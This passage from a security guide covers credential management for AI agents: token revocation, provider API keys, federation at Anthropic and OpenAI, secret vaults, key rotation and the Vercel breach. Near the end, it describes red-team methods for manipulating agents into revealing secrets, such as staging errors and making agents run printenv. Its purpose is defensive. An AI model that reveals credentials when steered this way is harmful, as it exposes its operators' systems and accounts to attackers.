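Suppose the delivery agent exchanges Maria's token at 12:09 for one that lasts an hour. At 12:10, an administrator revokes her token because she has changed jobs. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and that whether revoking the old one also revokes the new one depends on the system. The delivery agent's token may therefore work until 13:09.

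Tokens are only part of the problem, because services may also have stored an earlier permission decision or already accepted work (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*). If the delivery agent has scheduled an overnight export, the export may run without a new check of Maria's access. In Zhu and Wang's simulated tests, a scheduled action still went through after they cancelled the task, and also after they withdrew the authority at its source. It stopped only when the service that carried out the action also refused work under the old authority.

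Shutting down the delivery agent would be excessive, because it also works for the other 249 employees. Zhu and Wang's design ends only the work that depends on the revoked authority and lets the agent continue under any other valid authority.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two ways to make revoking a token also cut off the agents further down the chain. Agents can use tokens that last about five minutes, so a revocation takes effect at the next renewal, or the receiving service can check every earlier token in the chain at each request, which takes longer as the chain grows. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, recommends tokens that last less than an hour and by default allows at most three handovers. *AGENTCAP* (2026) checks every step each time, without reusing earlier results.

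Even with five-minute tokens, access can last almost ten minutes after it is revoked, unless the token service makes an exchanged token expire when the original does.

### When the user's authority is the wrong choice

A scheduled job has no signed-in user. The retailer's stock-forecasting job could run overnight with a manager's authority, but it would need a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential used to obtain new access tokens while the manager is away. The job would gain permissions whenever the manager did and might stop working when the manager left the company. The log would also attribute the job's actions to the manager, who was not involved. A service account with a narrow policy is the better choice here. Microsoft likewise recommends using the agent's own identity for scheduled tasks and monitoring.

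Sometimes one step of such a job, such as approving a large order, needs a person's authority. *AI Identity* describes a procedure for this called CIBA. The agent asks the company's identity provider for permission, the provider sends a request to the person's phone, and the agent gets a token only if the person approves.

A user's authority is also a poor limit when the user has far more access than the task needs, as the ServiceNow administrator did. A token that identifies both the user and the agent only partly solves this. If the head of the wholesale team may read and edit all 10,000 records and the briefing agent's policy allows only reading, the agent can't edit the records but can still read all of them. The retailer also needs a limit for each task, like the session policy that can confine the support assistant to one customer's orders. For a briefing before a call, ordinary code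 could set that limit using the customer's number from the calendar entry.

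## Connecting to the model provider

The retailer's customer database can check a token that names both Maria and the briefing agent. The model provider is an outside company with no record of Maria, so it can check only the credential that the agent's software sends with each prompt. An agent that uses Amazon Bedrock can authenticate with its AWS role. One that calls Anthropic, OpenAI or Google directly needs a credential from that company, which has usually been an API key.

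### What a thief can do with a provider key

Anyone who copies the retailer's provider key can send prompts from another computer at the retailer's expense, or sell that access to other people. Security firms call this *LLMjacking*. The extra calls also count towards the retailer's quota, so the support assistant may stop working.

Some keys also give access to stored data. Providers let customers upload documents for a model to consult, and *cache* long texts to avoid processing them again for every prompt. If the retailer has uploaded a file of past complaints, a thief with the key may be able to find the file and have a model repeat its contents.

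### How Google's public keys became secret

Companies can expose such a key without breaking any rule. A Google Cloud API key, a string beginning with `AIza`, can identify the project that pays for a Google map on a web page. Google's documentation told developers to paste the key into the page's code, and the security checklist for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, stated that API keys were not secrets. Google later accepted keys of the same format to authorize calls to its Gemini models.

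Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, described the result for Truffle Security in February 2026:

1. A developer creates a key for a map and publishes it in a website's code, as Google instructed.
2. Years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project to build a prototype.
3. The published key now works for Gemini too, unless somebody has restricted it to other services. Google doesn't warn the developer.

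New keys were unrestricted by default. An attacker could copy one from the page's source and request a list of the files stored in the project. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, Google now says that users can't download files they have uploaded. The attacker could still try attaching a stored file to a prompt and asking the model what the file contains.

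Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys that also worked for Gemini. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Attackers could have used any of the keys found, but the count doesn't show how many were used, and it excludes keys on pages outside the archive.

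Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the keys were working as intended. Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December, after seeing examples from its own websites, and had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini by 12 December.

In Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), one developer reports $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a Gemini key being stolen. A small business in Canada reported a $10,000 bill, and another developer reported one of $1 million.

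Google's remedy was a new type of key. A *standard key* identifies only the project that pays. An *authorisation key*, or auth key, belongs to a service account and works only for the Gemini API by default. Google also promises to block auth keys quickly when its systems detect a leak. It planned the change in four steps:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The Gemini API blocks unrestricted keys that have been idle for a long time |
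| 28 May | Google AI Studio, the company's website for Gemini developers, issues only auth keys |
| 19 June | The Gemini API rejects all unrestricted standard keys |
| September | The Gemini API rejects all standard keys, including restricted ones |

The first three steps took place, and Google confirmed the June step in a forum announcement. The September step probably did not happen on schedule. Tech Dev Notes found the deadline still in Google's documentation on 16 September but recorded its removal on 26 September. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?*, a security vendor's guide updated on 29 November, cites Google's documentation for the claim that Google rejects only unrestricted standard keys.

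Restricted standard keys therefore probably still work. A company can test its key by requesting the list of Gemini models with it. It should still switch to an auth key, because a standard key doesn't identify the caller and Google could set a new deadline.

### Choosing between keys and federation

Anthropic has made a similar change, and its *Authentication* now recommends keys that belong to a person or a service account. It calls the older keys legacy. Those belong to a *workspace*, a division of a customer's account with its own members and limits, and keep working after the person who created them leaves. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer workload identity federation.

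| Credential | Whose identity it carries | Where it works | Expiry | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic personal key | A user, with that user's permissions | One workspace, or all those where the user may call the API | Chosen at creation, can be never | The user loses access to the organisation |
| Anthropic service account key | A service account | One workspace, or all those the account can use | Chosen at creation, can be never | An administrator archives the account |
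| Anthropic workspace key (legacy) | Nobody's | Its workspace | May have none | An administrator archives the workspace |
| Anthropic federated token | A service account | One workspace | One minute to 24 hours | Expiry |
| OpenAI federated token | A service account | One project | At most one hour | Expiry |
| Google standard key | Nobody's, only a project | The services on its list of restrictions | No fixed date | Google rejects it if it is unrestricted |
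| Google auth key | A service account | The Gemini API by default | No fixed date | Google detects a leak |

The owner can also disable or delete any of the keys by hand. At Anthropic, only disabling is reversible.

OpenAI's ordinary API keys can also belong to a person or to a service account within a *project*, OpenAI's equivalent of a workspace. OpenAI's federated tokens can't call the interface for managing an organisation, which needs a separate admin key.

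A developer should use a personal key only for their own work. If the support assistant used one, the provider would attribute every call to the developer, and the assistant would stop working when the developer left. A service account key avoids both problems, but it is still a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it.

A key's workspace matters as much as its type. A service account at Anthropic can always use the organisation's Default Workspace, as well as any workspaces an administrator adds it to. Suppose the retailer runs production in the Default Workspace and creates a `support-demo` account for a workspace called `demos`. A key that covers every workspace the account can use would also work in production, so the retailer should limit the key to `demos` when creating it.

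An unrestricted personal key can be even more powerful. Anthropic's interface for administering an organisation rejects personal keys limited to one workspace but accepts unrestricted ones, which carry their owner's permissions. An administrator who uses an unrestricted key in a test script therefore gives that script administrative access.

Google warns that calls made with its auth keys don't appear in the service account's usage metrics, so an administrator looking there for idle accounts could disable one that the assistant uses every day. Google also suggests that developers who lack permission to create a key can start a project outside their company's organisation. A key created that way is outside the company's policies and will probably be missing from its inventory.

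Google also offers keyless access. Software that calls Gemini through Google Cloud's Vertex AI service, rather than AI Studio, can sign in as an ordinary Google Cloud service account.

### Setting up federation at Anthropic

Suppose the support assistant runs on the retailer's Kubernetes cluster and calls a model at Anthropic. The cluster already gives the assistant's pod a signed token with the subject `system:serviceaccount:production:support-assistant`. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how to exchange such a token for access to a model. An administrator first creates three things:

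1. An *issuer*, which tells Anthropic to trust tokens signed by the retailer's cluster. Anthropic normally downloads the cluster's public keys to check signatures. If the cluster isn't reachable from the internet, the administrator can paste the keys in.
2. A *service account* at Anthropic, which the administrator adds to the production workspace.
3. A *federation rule*, which states which tokens from the issuer may act as that account.

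In outline, the rule could look like this:

```
issuer:                  https://cluster.retailer.example
subject_prefix:          system:serviceaccount:production:support-assistant
audience:                https://api.anthropic.com
service account:         support-assistant
workspace:               production
scope:                   workspace:developer
token_lifetime_seconds:  3600
```

Despite its name, `subject_prefix` requires an exact match unless the value ends in `*`. With `system:serviceaccount:production:*`, every pod in the production namespace could use the assistant's account at Anthropic. The rule can omit the audience, but the retailer should include it and configure the pod to request a separate token with that audience. Otherwise Anthropic could accept a token that the cluster issued for another service.

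When the assistant starts, it sends its Kubernetes token to Anthropic in a request like this:

```
{
  "grant_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer",
  "assertion": "KUBERNETES-TOKEN",
  "federation_rule_id": "fdrl_...",
  "organization_id": "...",
  "service_account_id": "svac_...",
  "workspace_id": "wrkspc_..."
}
```

Anthropic checks the token's signature and compares its claims with the named rule. If they match, it returns an access token for the service account, which the assistant sends with each prompt. Anthropic's software libraries handle the exchange and repeat it before the token expires. The identifiers in the request can go in an ordinary configuration file, because they are useless without a valid Kubernetes token.

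Federation doesn't narrow what the assistant may do, because the default scope, `workspace:developer`, gives the same access as an API key for that workspace. Anthropic warns that a permanent cloud key able to create identity tokens undermines federation.

### Setting up federation at OpenAI

OpenAI uses the same parts under different names:

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted issuer | Federation issuer | Workload identity provider |
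| Account | Service account, added to workspaces | Service account in one project |
| Matching rule | Federation rule | Service account mapping |
| Audience check | Optional part of the rule | Required for every signed token |
| Permissions | Same as an API key by default | The account's own, which the mapping can narrow |
| What the request names | The rule, account and workspace | The provider and account |

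For the support assistant, an administrator would register the cluster's issuer address and audience, then create a mapping that requires the assistant's exact subject. OpenAI issues a token only if exactly one active mapping for the requested account matches. Every claim in the mapping must match, and a value may contain `*` only at the end.

The optional permissions are useful for an agent that only sends prompts. If the mapping lists no permissions, the token has all the service account's permissions. The sample response in OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* contains a token with only two, `api.model.read` and `api.model.request`. The retailer could give the assistant's mapping the same two and test whether the token allows access to uploaded files.

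If the administrator uploads the cluster's public keys, somebody has to update them before the cluster starts signing tokens with a new key. Otherwise OpenAI rejects the new tokens and the assistant can't use the model.

OpenAI also accepts an X.509 certificate in place of a signed token. The program must then present both an accepted certificate and the access token with each model request, so a stolen token doesn't work on its own. But OpenAI checks the two separately, so someone with a different accepted certificate could use a stolen token. The exchange also doesn't check certificate revocation lists, so the retailer can't use them to block a stolen certificate.

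### How long a federated token lasts

Anthropic calculates an access token's lifetime from both the rule and the identity token:

lifetime = the lesser of the rule's lifetime and 2 × the identity token's remaining life, but at least 60 seconds

Suppose the rule allows 3,600 seconds and the assistant's Kubernetes token has 600 seconds left. Twice 600 is 1,200, which is less than 3,600, so the access token lasts 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. OpenAI is stricter, because its access token never outlives the identity token:

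| Identity token's remaining life | Anthropic, with a 3,600-second rule | OpenAI, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 7,200 seconds | 3,600 seconds | 3,600 seconds |
| 600 seconds | 1,200 seconds | 600 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |

These rules limit how long an attacker can extend stolen access by exchanging tokens. When every exchange granted an hour, the attacker who copied the assistant's identity token at 12:05, ten minutes before it expired, could keep access until 13:14. At Anthropic, the attacker gets the longest access by exchanging the token immediately, which gives access until 12:25. An exchange at 12:14 gives only two minutes, until 12:16. At OpenAI, access ends by 12:15 no matter when the exchange takes place.

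Neither rule helps much if the identity token lasts a long time. A thief who stole a Kubernetes token valid for a year could use it to get a new hour-long access token from either provider at any time during that year. The retailer should therefore set a short lifetime in the pod's configuration, as well as in Anthropic's rule.

Because tokens are short-lived, the assistant depends on regular token exchanges. Anthropic's libraries first try to renew a token 120 seconds before it expires. If that fails, they keep using the old token, but a failed renewal in the last 30 seconds causes an error. An outage in the exchange can therefore stop the assistant even when the model is available.

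### When an old key overrides the new setup

A company can configure federation correctly and still use its old API key. Anthropic's libraries check for credentials in a fixed order and use the first one they find. They check for a key written into the program first, then the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, and later the federation variables. If the old variable remains in the assistant's container, every request still uses the permanent key, and nothing appears to be wrong because the model keeps answering.

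Anthropic's migration procedure guards against this:

1. Set up federation while the old key is still in use.
2. Run `ant auth status` inside the workload to see which credential it is using. At this stage it should be the old key.
3. Remove `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` from the container, the build system and any start-up scripts.
4. Run the command again and confirm that the workload now uses federation.
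5. Delete the old key in Anthropic's console.

The last step, deleting the key, matters even if the assistant no longer needs it, because any forgotten copy will work until then. Deletion also exposes mistakes, since anything that still uses the key will fail.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does the opposite. Federation for Codex is in beta and needs two environment variables. If either is present, Codex uses federation instead of API keys, access tokens and stored logins. If the setup is incomplete, Codex therefore returns an error instead of falling back to an old key. This is safer but can interrupt work during a migration. The rule applies to Codex, and other software that uses OpenAI's API may behave differently.

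Google's libraries have a similar problem. They accept either `GEMINI_API_KEY` or `GOOGLE_API_KEY`, and use `GOOGLE_API_KEY` if both are set. A developer who adds a new auth key as `GEMINI_API_KEY` may therefore keep using an old standard key set as `GOOGLE_API_KEY`.

### Apps on customers' devices

No provider key should go into a web page or mobile app, because anyone who has the page or app can extract it. Usually, the page or app instead calls the company's own server, which holds the key and calls the model. The server should require users to sign in and limit how much each one can use the model. Otherwise, strangers can run up the bill without seeing the key.

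Apple apps can call Anthropic directly using App Attest. Apple's service confirms that the app is a genuine, unmodified copy, and Anthropic then issues the device a one-hour token that can only be used to send messages to a model. Firebase has a comparable check called App Check. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that Firebase would start requiring it for Gemini calls from apps on 2 November, with an option to delay until 21 January 2027. These checks confirm which app is calling, but a person can still misuse a genuine copy.

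### Which limits stop requests

Some settings that look like spending limits only send a message. Google recommends billing alerts, which notify the owner when costs rise but leave the key working. If an alert arrived at 2 am and went unread until 9 am, charges at the reported theft's rate of $1,700 an hour would grow by another $11,900.

| Control | Does it stop requests? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
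| Billing alert | No | Somebody has to read it and act |
| Prepaid credit at Google | Yes, once the balance runs out | Automatic top-ups keep the key working |
| Rate limit | Yes, above a set number of requests in a given time | Slower use can continue indefinitely |
| Address allowlist | Yes, from addresses not on the list | Misuse through the company's own server |
| Website restriction | Only from callers that report their website honestly | A script can fake the website's name |
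| Expiry date | Yes, after that date | Use before that date |

Prepaid credit is the simplest hard limit for a demo that uses Gemini. When the balance runs out, Google returns an error. The minimum purchase fell to $5 in September 2026, so the retailer could give a demo a small balance and leave automatic top-ups off. Sharing credit between the demo and production would be a poor choice, because a thief who used it up through the demo could also stop the assistant.

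A rate limit caps spending only if the cost of each request is also capped, because one long prompt to an expensive model can cost far more than a typical question. Suppose the demo may send ten requests a minute and each costs at most two cents. A thief who sent requests at the maximum rate all day could spend up to 10 × 1,440 × $0.02 = $288.

Providers use words such as "budget" and "limit" for both alerts and hard caps. Before relying on such a setting, the retailer should set it to a very small amount in a test workspace or project and keep sending requests until the provider refuses one. If the provider never refuses, the setting is only an alert. The test should use a small model, and someone should supervise it.

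Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all restrict use to listed IP addresses. OpenAI also applies this check to federated tokens. An allowlist works well for the production assistant, whose requests leave through the retailer's own network. It is less useful for a demo on a hosting service whose outgoing addresses change or are shared with other customers. Like the network condition in the assistant's AWS policy, an allowlist doesn't stop misuse by prompt injection.

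A separate workspace or project for demos makes several of these controls practical. An Anthropic workspace has its own rate limits and usage records, so heavy use of the demo is recorded separately from production use. At Google, a separate project also prevents the demo's key from accessing files that production has uploaded. For a sales meeting, the retailer could create an Anthropic service account key that works only in the `demos` workspace and expires after seven days. The expiry date can't be changed, so a longer trial needs a new key.

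Deleting a stolen key may not disable it immediately. Enterprise DNA reports that the security firm Aikido created and deleted ten Google API keys in May 2026 and found that deleted keys kept working for up to 23 minutes. At $1,700 an hour, that delay could cost about $650. The retailer should keep watching its usage after deleting the key.

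## Storing and rotating the keys that remain

Federation lets the support assistant call its model without a stored key, but some of the other systems it uses accept only stored keys. The retailer's old ticket system issues one fixed token. Its PostgreSQL order database expects a user name and password. The parcel-tracking service, like many small providers, gives each customer an API key. NHI Management Group points out that older middleware, third-party appliances and networks with no outside connection may not support federation either.

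Teams often copy the same AI key into repositories, settings and scripts and rarely replace it on a schedule, according to *The Convergence of Cloud Secrets & AI Risk* (2026), a report by the security vendor SentinelOne on more than 11,000 customer environments. If every application fetches its keys from a vault, a team can replace each key in one place.

### From request to release

HashiCorp Vault is a widely used vault that companies can run themselves. With the login and permission rules in HashiCorp's *Policies*, the assistant would get its ticket token in six steps:

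1. The assistant sends the vault its Kubernetes token and the name of a vault role.
2. The vault asks Kubernetes whether the token is still valid, then checks that the role accepts the assistant's service account and namespace.
3. The vault returns its own token, which carries the role's policies.
4. The assistant presents this vault token and requests a secret by its path, which works like a file name.
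5. The vault checks the policies and refuses any path they don't allow.
6. The vault decrypts the secret, logs the release and returns the secret.

The retailer should set the lifetime of the vault token itself. The sample login response in HashiCorp's *Kubernetes auth method* contains a token valid for 2,764,800 seconds, or 32 days.

An administrator may also have to turn on the audit log. OpenBao, an open-source vault derived from HashiCorp's, records nothing until then, according to its *Audit devices* documentation. Once logging is on, OpenBao refuses any request it can't record, apart from a few system functions. The log contains a keyed hash of most text values instead of the values themselves. An investigator who finds a leaked key can compute its hash and search the log for everything that received it. The log doesn't hash numbers, so a numeric password should be stored as text.

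The log records nothing after a secret is released. It shows that the assistant fetched the ticket token at 12:05, but only the ticket system can show what anyone did with the token afterwards.

### Envelope encryption

Vaults commonly use two layers of keys, which is called *envelope encryption*. When a customer saves a secret in Secrets Manager, AWS's vault service, the service requests a new 256-bit data key and encrypts the secret with it. A second service, which holds a master key, encrypts the data key. Secrets Manager stores the encrypted data key with the encrypted secret and removes the unencrypted data key from memory. To release the secret, it has the second service decrypt the data key, then uses that key to decrypt the secret.

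Someone who steals the stored data can't read the secrets without the master key. Encryption doesn't stop a caller who passes the policy check, because the vault decrypts the secret for that caller. The retailer can add a second check by creating its own master key for a group of secrets. A caller then needs permission both to use that key and to read the secret.

Secrets Manager doesn't encrypt a secret's name, description or tags, so these shouldn't contain anything confidential. Replacing the master key doesn't replace the secrets, so a thief who has already copied the ticket token can keep using it.

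### The first secret

If the assistant needed a password to open the vault, the retailer would have to keep that password somewhere outside it, probably in the configuration file that the demo copied. Anyone who found the password could fetch everything else. HashiCorp calls this first credential *secret zero*.

Workload identity solves the problem because the platform that started the assistant can vouch for it. On the retailer's cluster, an administrator would create this vault role:

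```
vault write auth/kubernetes/role/support-assistant \
  bound_service_account_names=support-assistant \
  bound_service_account_namespaces=production \
  audience=vault \
  policies=support-assistant \
  ttl=1h
```

The vault now accepts the `support-assistant` account only from the `production` namespace and gives it a vault token that lasts an hour. The vault will reject the same request from a copy of the assistant in the `demo` namespace. Nothing in the command or the assistant's configuration is secret.

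A machine without a workload identity still needs a first secret, and NHI Management Group warns that such exceptions are the easiest for an attacker to find and reuse. HashiCorp Vault can reduce this risk by delivering the secret in a temporary wrapper. One of HashiCorp's example policies limits the wrapper to 90 seconds, so a copy found in a message after that is useless. The secret still needs protection on the machine once it is unwrapped.

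### A narrow path policy

Giving every artifact its own identity achieves little if they all receive this vault policy:

```
path "secret/data/*" {
  capabilities = ["read"]
}
```

An attacker who takes over any of the retailer's ten artifacts can then read every stored key, just as with the shared `ai-apps` account. Dividing the vault by team, as in the example in HashiCorp's *Introduction to policies*, reduces the damage, but each workload can still read all of its team's secrets.

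The support assistant needs three paths:

```
path "secret/data/production/support-assistant/ticket-token" {
  capabilities = ["read"]
}
path "secret/data/production/support-assistant/parcel-key" {
  capabilities = ["read"]
}
path "database/creds/orders-read" {
  capabilities = ["read"]
}
```

Version 2 of the vault's key-value store requires `data/` in the policy path, so a policy written for version 1 won't match unless `data/` is added. The assistant can't change secrets or list the names of other secrets. If it had permission to list them, the vault would return the names without filtering them by policy.

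Wildcards are as risky here as in federation rules, because `secret/data/production/support-assistant*` would also cover a folder called `support-assistant-admin`. A company with many artifacts can instead write one template that the vault fills in with the caller's details. The template should include the service account's name as well as the namespace, because with the namespace alone, every artifact in `production` can read the others' keys.

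HashiCorp Vault can also take the path from an annotation on the Kubernetes service account. Anyone who can edit that annotation can choose which secrets the account may read, so the retailer should restrict who can change it.

### Leases and dynamic secrets

The third path in the assistant's policy gives it a dynamic secret. Although the permission is called `read`, each request makes the vault create a new database user, as HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* describes. The retailer decides what that user may do by giving the vault a template:

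```
CREATE ROLE "{{username}}" WITH LOGIN PASSWORD '{{password}}'
  VALID UNTIL '{{expiration}}';
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO "{{username}}";
```

The vault policy controls who can get a login, and the last line of the template limits that login to reading `orders`. If that line granted access to every table, the narrow vault policy would not restrict which tables the login could reach. Each running copy of the assistant gets a different user name, so the database log shows which copy ran a query.

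Every dynamic secret comes with a *lease*, which records how long the secret is valid and whether the client can renew it. When the lease ends, the vault removes the database user. HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains that an administrator can also end a lease early, or end every lease issued under one path. If the retailer suspects a break-in at the order database, an administrator can cancel all the logins created through `database/creds/orders-read` with one command. Revoking a vault token also ends all the leases created with it.

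The ticket token has no lease because the vault only stores it. Revoking the assistant's vault token stops the assistant from fetching the ticket token again, but any existing copy keeps working until somebody cancels the ticket token in the ticket system.

Some software can't handle a user name that changes every hour. HashiCorp Vault can instead keep one database user and replace its password on a schedule. This is easier to introduce, but every client with access gets the same login, so the database log doesn't show which client used it.

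The vault needs a powerful database account of its own to create database users. HashiCorp recommends creating a separate account for this and having the vault change its password immediately, so that nobody else knows it. An attacker who takes over the vault can still use that account.

### How long an unnoticed leak stays useful

Suppose the retailer replaces a key every 90 days, and somebody copies it unnoticed. If the copying is equally likely to happen at any point in the key's life, the copy works for an average of 45 days. With a login that lasts one hour, the average is 30 minutes, or 1/2,160 as long.

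That factor overstates the benefit against a fast attacker. For a credential that lives for a time *T*, the chance that a copy still works at a time *t* after the leak is

1 − t / T, or zero once t exceeds T

| Time from leak to first use | Chance it works, 90-day key | Chance it works, one-hour login |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 day | 99% | 0% |
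| 30 days | 67% | 0% |

A login that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old log the next day, but it offers little protection against an automated attacker. The AI agent in Microsoft's case was extracting data five minutes after it started searching.

Renewal can also make a one-hour login last much longer. HashiCorp's example role has a default lease of one hour and a maximum of 24 hours. If the assistant keeps renewing its lease, the same user name and password work for 24 hours, and the average exposure rises to 12 hours. The retailer can avoid this by setting the maximum to one hour, so the assistant has to request a new login every hour.

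Neither schedule helps if the leak continues. For example, a program that logs its password every time it starts will log the new one too.

### Getting the secret to the program

The way a program receives a secret determines who else on the machine can read it. An *environment variable*, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, is the most common method and one of the easiest to leak. On Linux, any process running as the same user as the application can read its variables, and programs the application starts inherit them, according to a guide by Agent Zone. CyberArk notes that on Kubernetes, a developer who can run commands in a pod can print every variable with one command.

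Trend Micro's *Unleashing Chaos* shows an `OPENAI_API_KEY` variable in the memory of the Windows calculator, which has no use for it. It also describes an application that loads such a key and sends it, along with usage data, to an outside company. theluckystrike's *Secure Environment Variable Management* warns that crash-reporting tools often collect environment variables too.

The main alternatives are a file that the platform provides to the program, a direct request to the vault, and a *sidecar* (a helper container in the same pod). The sidecar logs in to the vault with the pod's token, fetches the secret and writes it to a shared folder held in memory.

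| Delivery | Who on the machine can read it | Logs and crash reports | When the secret changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The program, programs it starts, others running as the same user, and administrators | Crash reports and debugging output often include it | The program needs a restart |
| Mounted file | Any process with permission to read the file, and administrators | Absent from lists of variables, but a memory dump can include it after the program reads it | The file can update without a restart, but the program must read it again |
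| Direct request, kept in memory | The program, and anyone able to inspect its memory | A full memory dump can include it | The program requests the new value |
| Sidecar with a memory-only folder | Any container that can read the folder, and administrators | Same as for a file, but the secret isn't written to disk | The sidecar updates the file, and the program must read it again |

With any of these methods, a program that prints the secret in an error message puts it in the log.

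Experts disagree about whether applications should read secrets from files. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's security white paper, which CyberArk quotes, recommends shared folders held in memory over environment variables. Google Cloud advises against both files and environment variables. A file is risky if the application has a directory traversal flaw, which lets an outsider request files that were not meant to be shared. Google Cloud recommends that programs on its Kubernetes service fetch secrets through a client library, using their workload identity.

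The retailer can follow Google's advice for the assistant because it controls the code. For purchased software it can't change, a sidecar with a memory-only folder is a good alternative. An environment variable can still hold the name of the secret in the vault. Arcjet describes a program that reads this name at startup, fetches the value and keeps it in memory. A crash report that includes the variable then reveals only the name.

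All four methods leave the key somewhere the application can read it, which is a particular problem if the application is an agent that can run commands.

### The Vercel breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications, and its customers often store database passwords and provider keys in its environment variables. In April 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had read some of these variables. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attack began at Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. The attacker used the access gained there to take over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted customers' variables.

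The attacker got the variables Vercel classed as "non-sensitive", which meant that its systems could turn them back into readable text. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reports that the sensitive setting was off by default, so even a database password was classed as non-sensitive unless the developer turned the setting on.

SANS reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypted all of these variables. The bulletin also describes the attacker decrypting them, although Trend Micro wrote that they were not encrypted in storage. Encryption didn't protect the variables because the attacker had reached systems that could decrypt them.

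Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers and later found a few more affected accounts. It didn't publish a total or say when the attacker first got in. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, about a leaked key, and said the key had existed only in Vercel. This single report doesn't establish how the key leaked, but it is a good reason to act on such warnings immediately.

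Vercel told customers to replace every credential stored in a non-sensitive variable, and to do so before deleting any projects. The attacker's copy of a key still works after a project is deleted, until the service that issued the key cancels it. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October and has announced stronger defaults. Customers should still check whether each existing variable is marked sensitive.

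### Replacing a key without downtime

If a service accepts two keys at once, the retailer can replace one without interrupting the assistant:

1. **Create** a second key with no more permissions than the job needs.
2. **Deploy** it by saving it in the vault as a new version and making the assistant fetch it. A program that reads its key only at start-up needs a restart.
3. **Confirm use** in the service's own records. The new key should be handling requests, and the old one should have been idle for long enough to cover weekly or monthly jobs.
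4. **Disable** the old key for a few days, so that somebody can restore it if a forgotten program fails.
5. **Delete** the old key.

A thief can also use the old key until the fourth step, so a longer overlap gives the thief more time. With 90-day rotation and a seven-day overlap, a key that leaks during its 90 days of normal use works for an average of 52 days after the leak, compared with 45 days without the overlap.

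If the ticket system allows only one token per account, the retailer can create two accounts with the same narrow permissions and alternate between them. If the system allows only one account, the assistant will stop briefly while the token is replaced, so the retailer should schedule the replacement for a quiet hour.

Turning on automatic rotation can cause an outage. When an administrator puts an existing database user under HashiCorp Vault's control, Vault by default changes the user's password immediately, and any program still using the old password fails. HashiCorp provides a setting that postpones the first change until the programs fetch their password from Vault.

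Somebody also needs to watch for failed rotations. If the retailer allows password changes only during one hour each Saturday and a change fails in that hour, the vault waits until the following Saturday, so the old password lasts two weeks instead of one.

### Cloud secret managers and self-run vaults

The retailer can use its cloud provider's secret manager or run a vault itself:

| | Cloud secret manager | Self-run vault |
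|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usage charges, but little staff time | Servers, backups, upgrades and staff on call, plus a licence for some features |
| Availability | The provider runs it and may offer copies in other regions | The retailer runs several servers and has to restore them after a failure |
| Lock-in | Uses one cloud's identity system and interface | Runs on any cloud, but applications still depend on its interface |

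A self-run vault also has a first-secret problem. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* explains that its vault starts *sealed*, which means it can't decrypt its own data. By default, several people must each enter part of a key to unseal it, and they must repeat this for every server that restarts. The retailer can use a cloud key to unseal the vault automatically, but if somebody permanently deletes that key, the retailer can't recover the vault, even from backups.

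Logging can also cause an outage. OpenBao recommends at least two log destinations, because it stops answering if it can't record requests. A second destination helps when the first returns an error, but if either one hangs, requests wait until it recovers.

Short leases make these outages more serious. If the assistant requests a new one-hour database login every 40 minutes, it can always keep working through a 20-minute vault outage. A longer outage may stop it from reading orders even though the database is working. A 24-hour login would give the retailer's staff more time to repair the vault, but a thief who stole the login could also use it for longer.

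Infisical's *Google Cloud Secret Manager* calls Google's service the obvious starting point for a team that builds only on Google Cloud, but warns that moving to another product later is painful. Infisical sells a competing product. The retailer can make a later move easier by putting all the code that fetches secrets in one small module.

The retailer uses one cloud and has a handful of fixed keys, so it should choose that cloud's secret manager. Running its own vault becomes worthwhile if it has staff who can restore the vault at night and either uses several clouds or needs dynamic logins for many databases.

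## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

The vault releases the parcel-tracking key to the support assistant because the assistant proves its identity. If the assistant can then read files or run commands, a ticket containing malicious instructions may make it reveal the key.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes what the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, found when it examined several agents over six months. The usual advice to pass secrets in environment variables is reasonable when only a company's own code runs in the container. But if an agent can run commands there, an attacker who steers it can make it run `printenv`, which lists every variable. The testers also found tokens in Git repositories, command histories and `.env` files, where developers keep settings.

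The testers could get the agents' secrets through the chat window even when the agents' outgoing connections were blocked. They gave an agent ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, then pretended to discover that the errors were related to its secrets, and the agent revealed the secrets. An instruction never to reveal secrets offers little protection, since it depends on the same model that the attacker is manipulating.

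### The five-stage exposure chain

Kenney and colleagues divide such a leak into five stages. The third column applies each one to the support assistant:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Somebody puts a reusable secret where the model or its tools can read it | A developer pastes the parcel key into the assistant's instructions |
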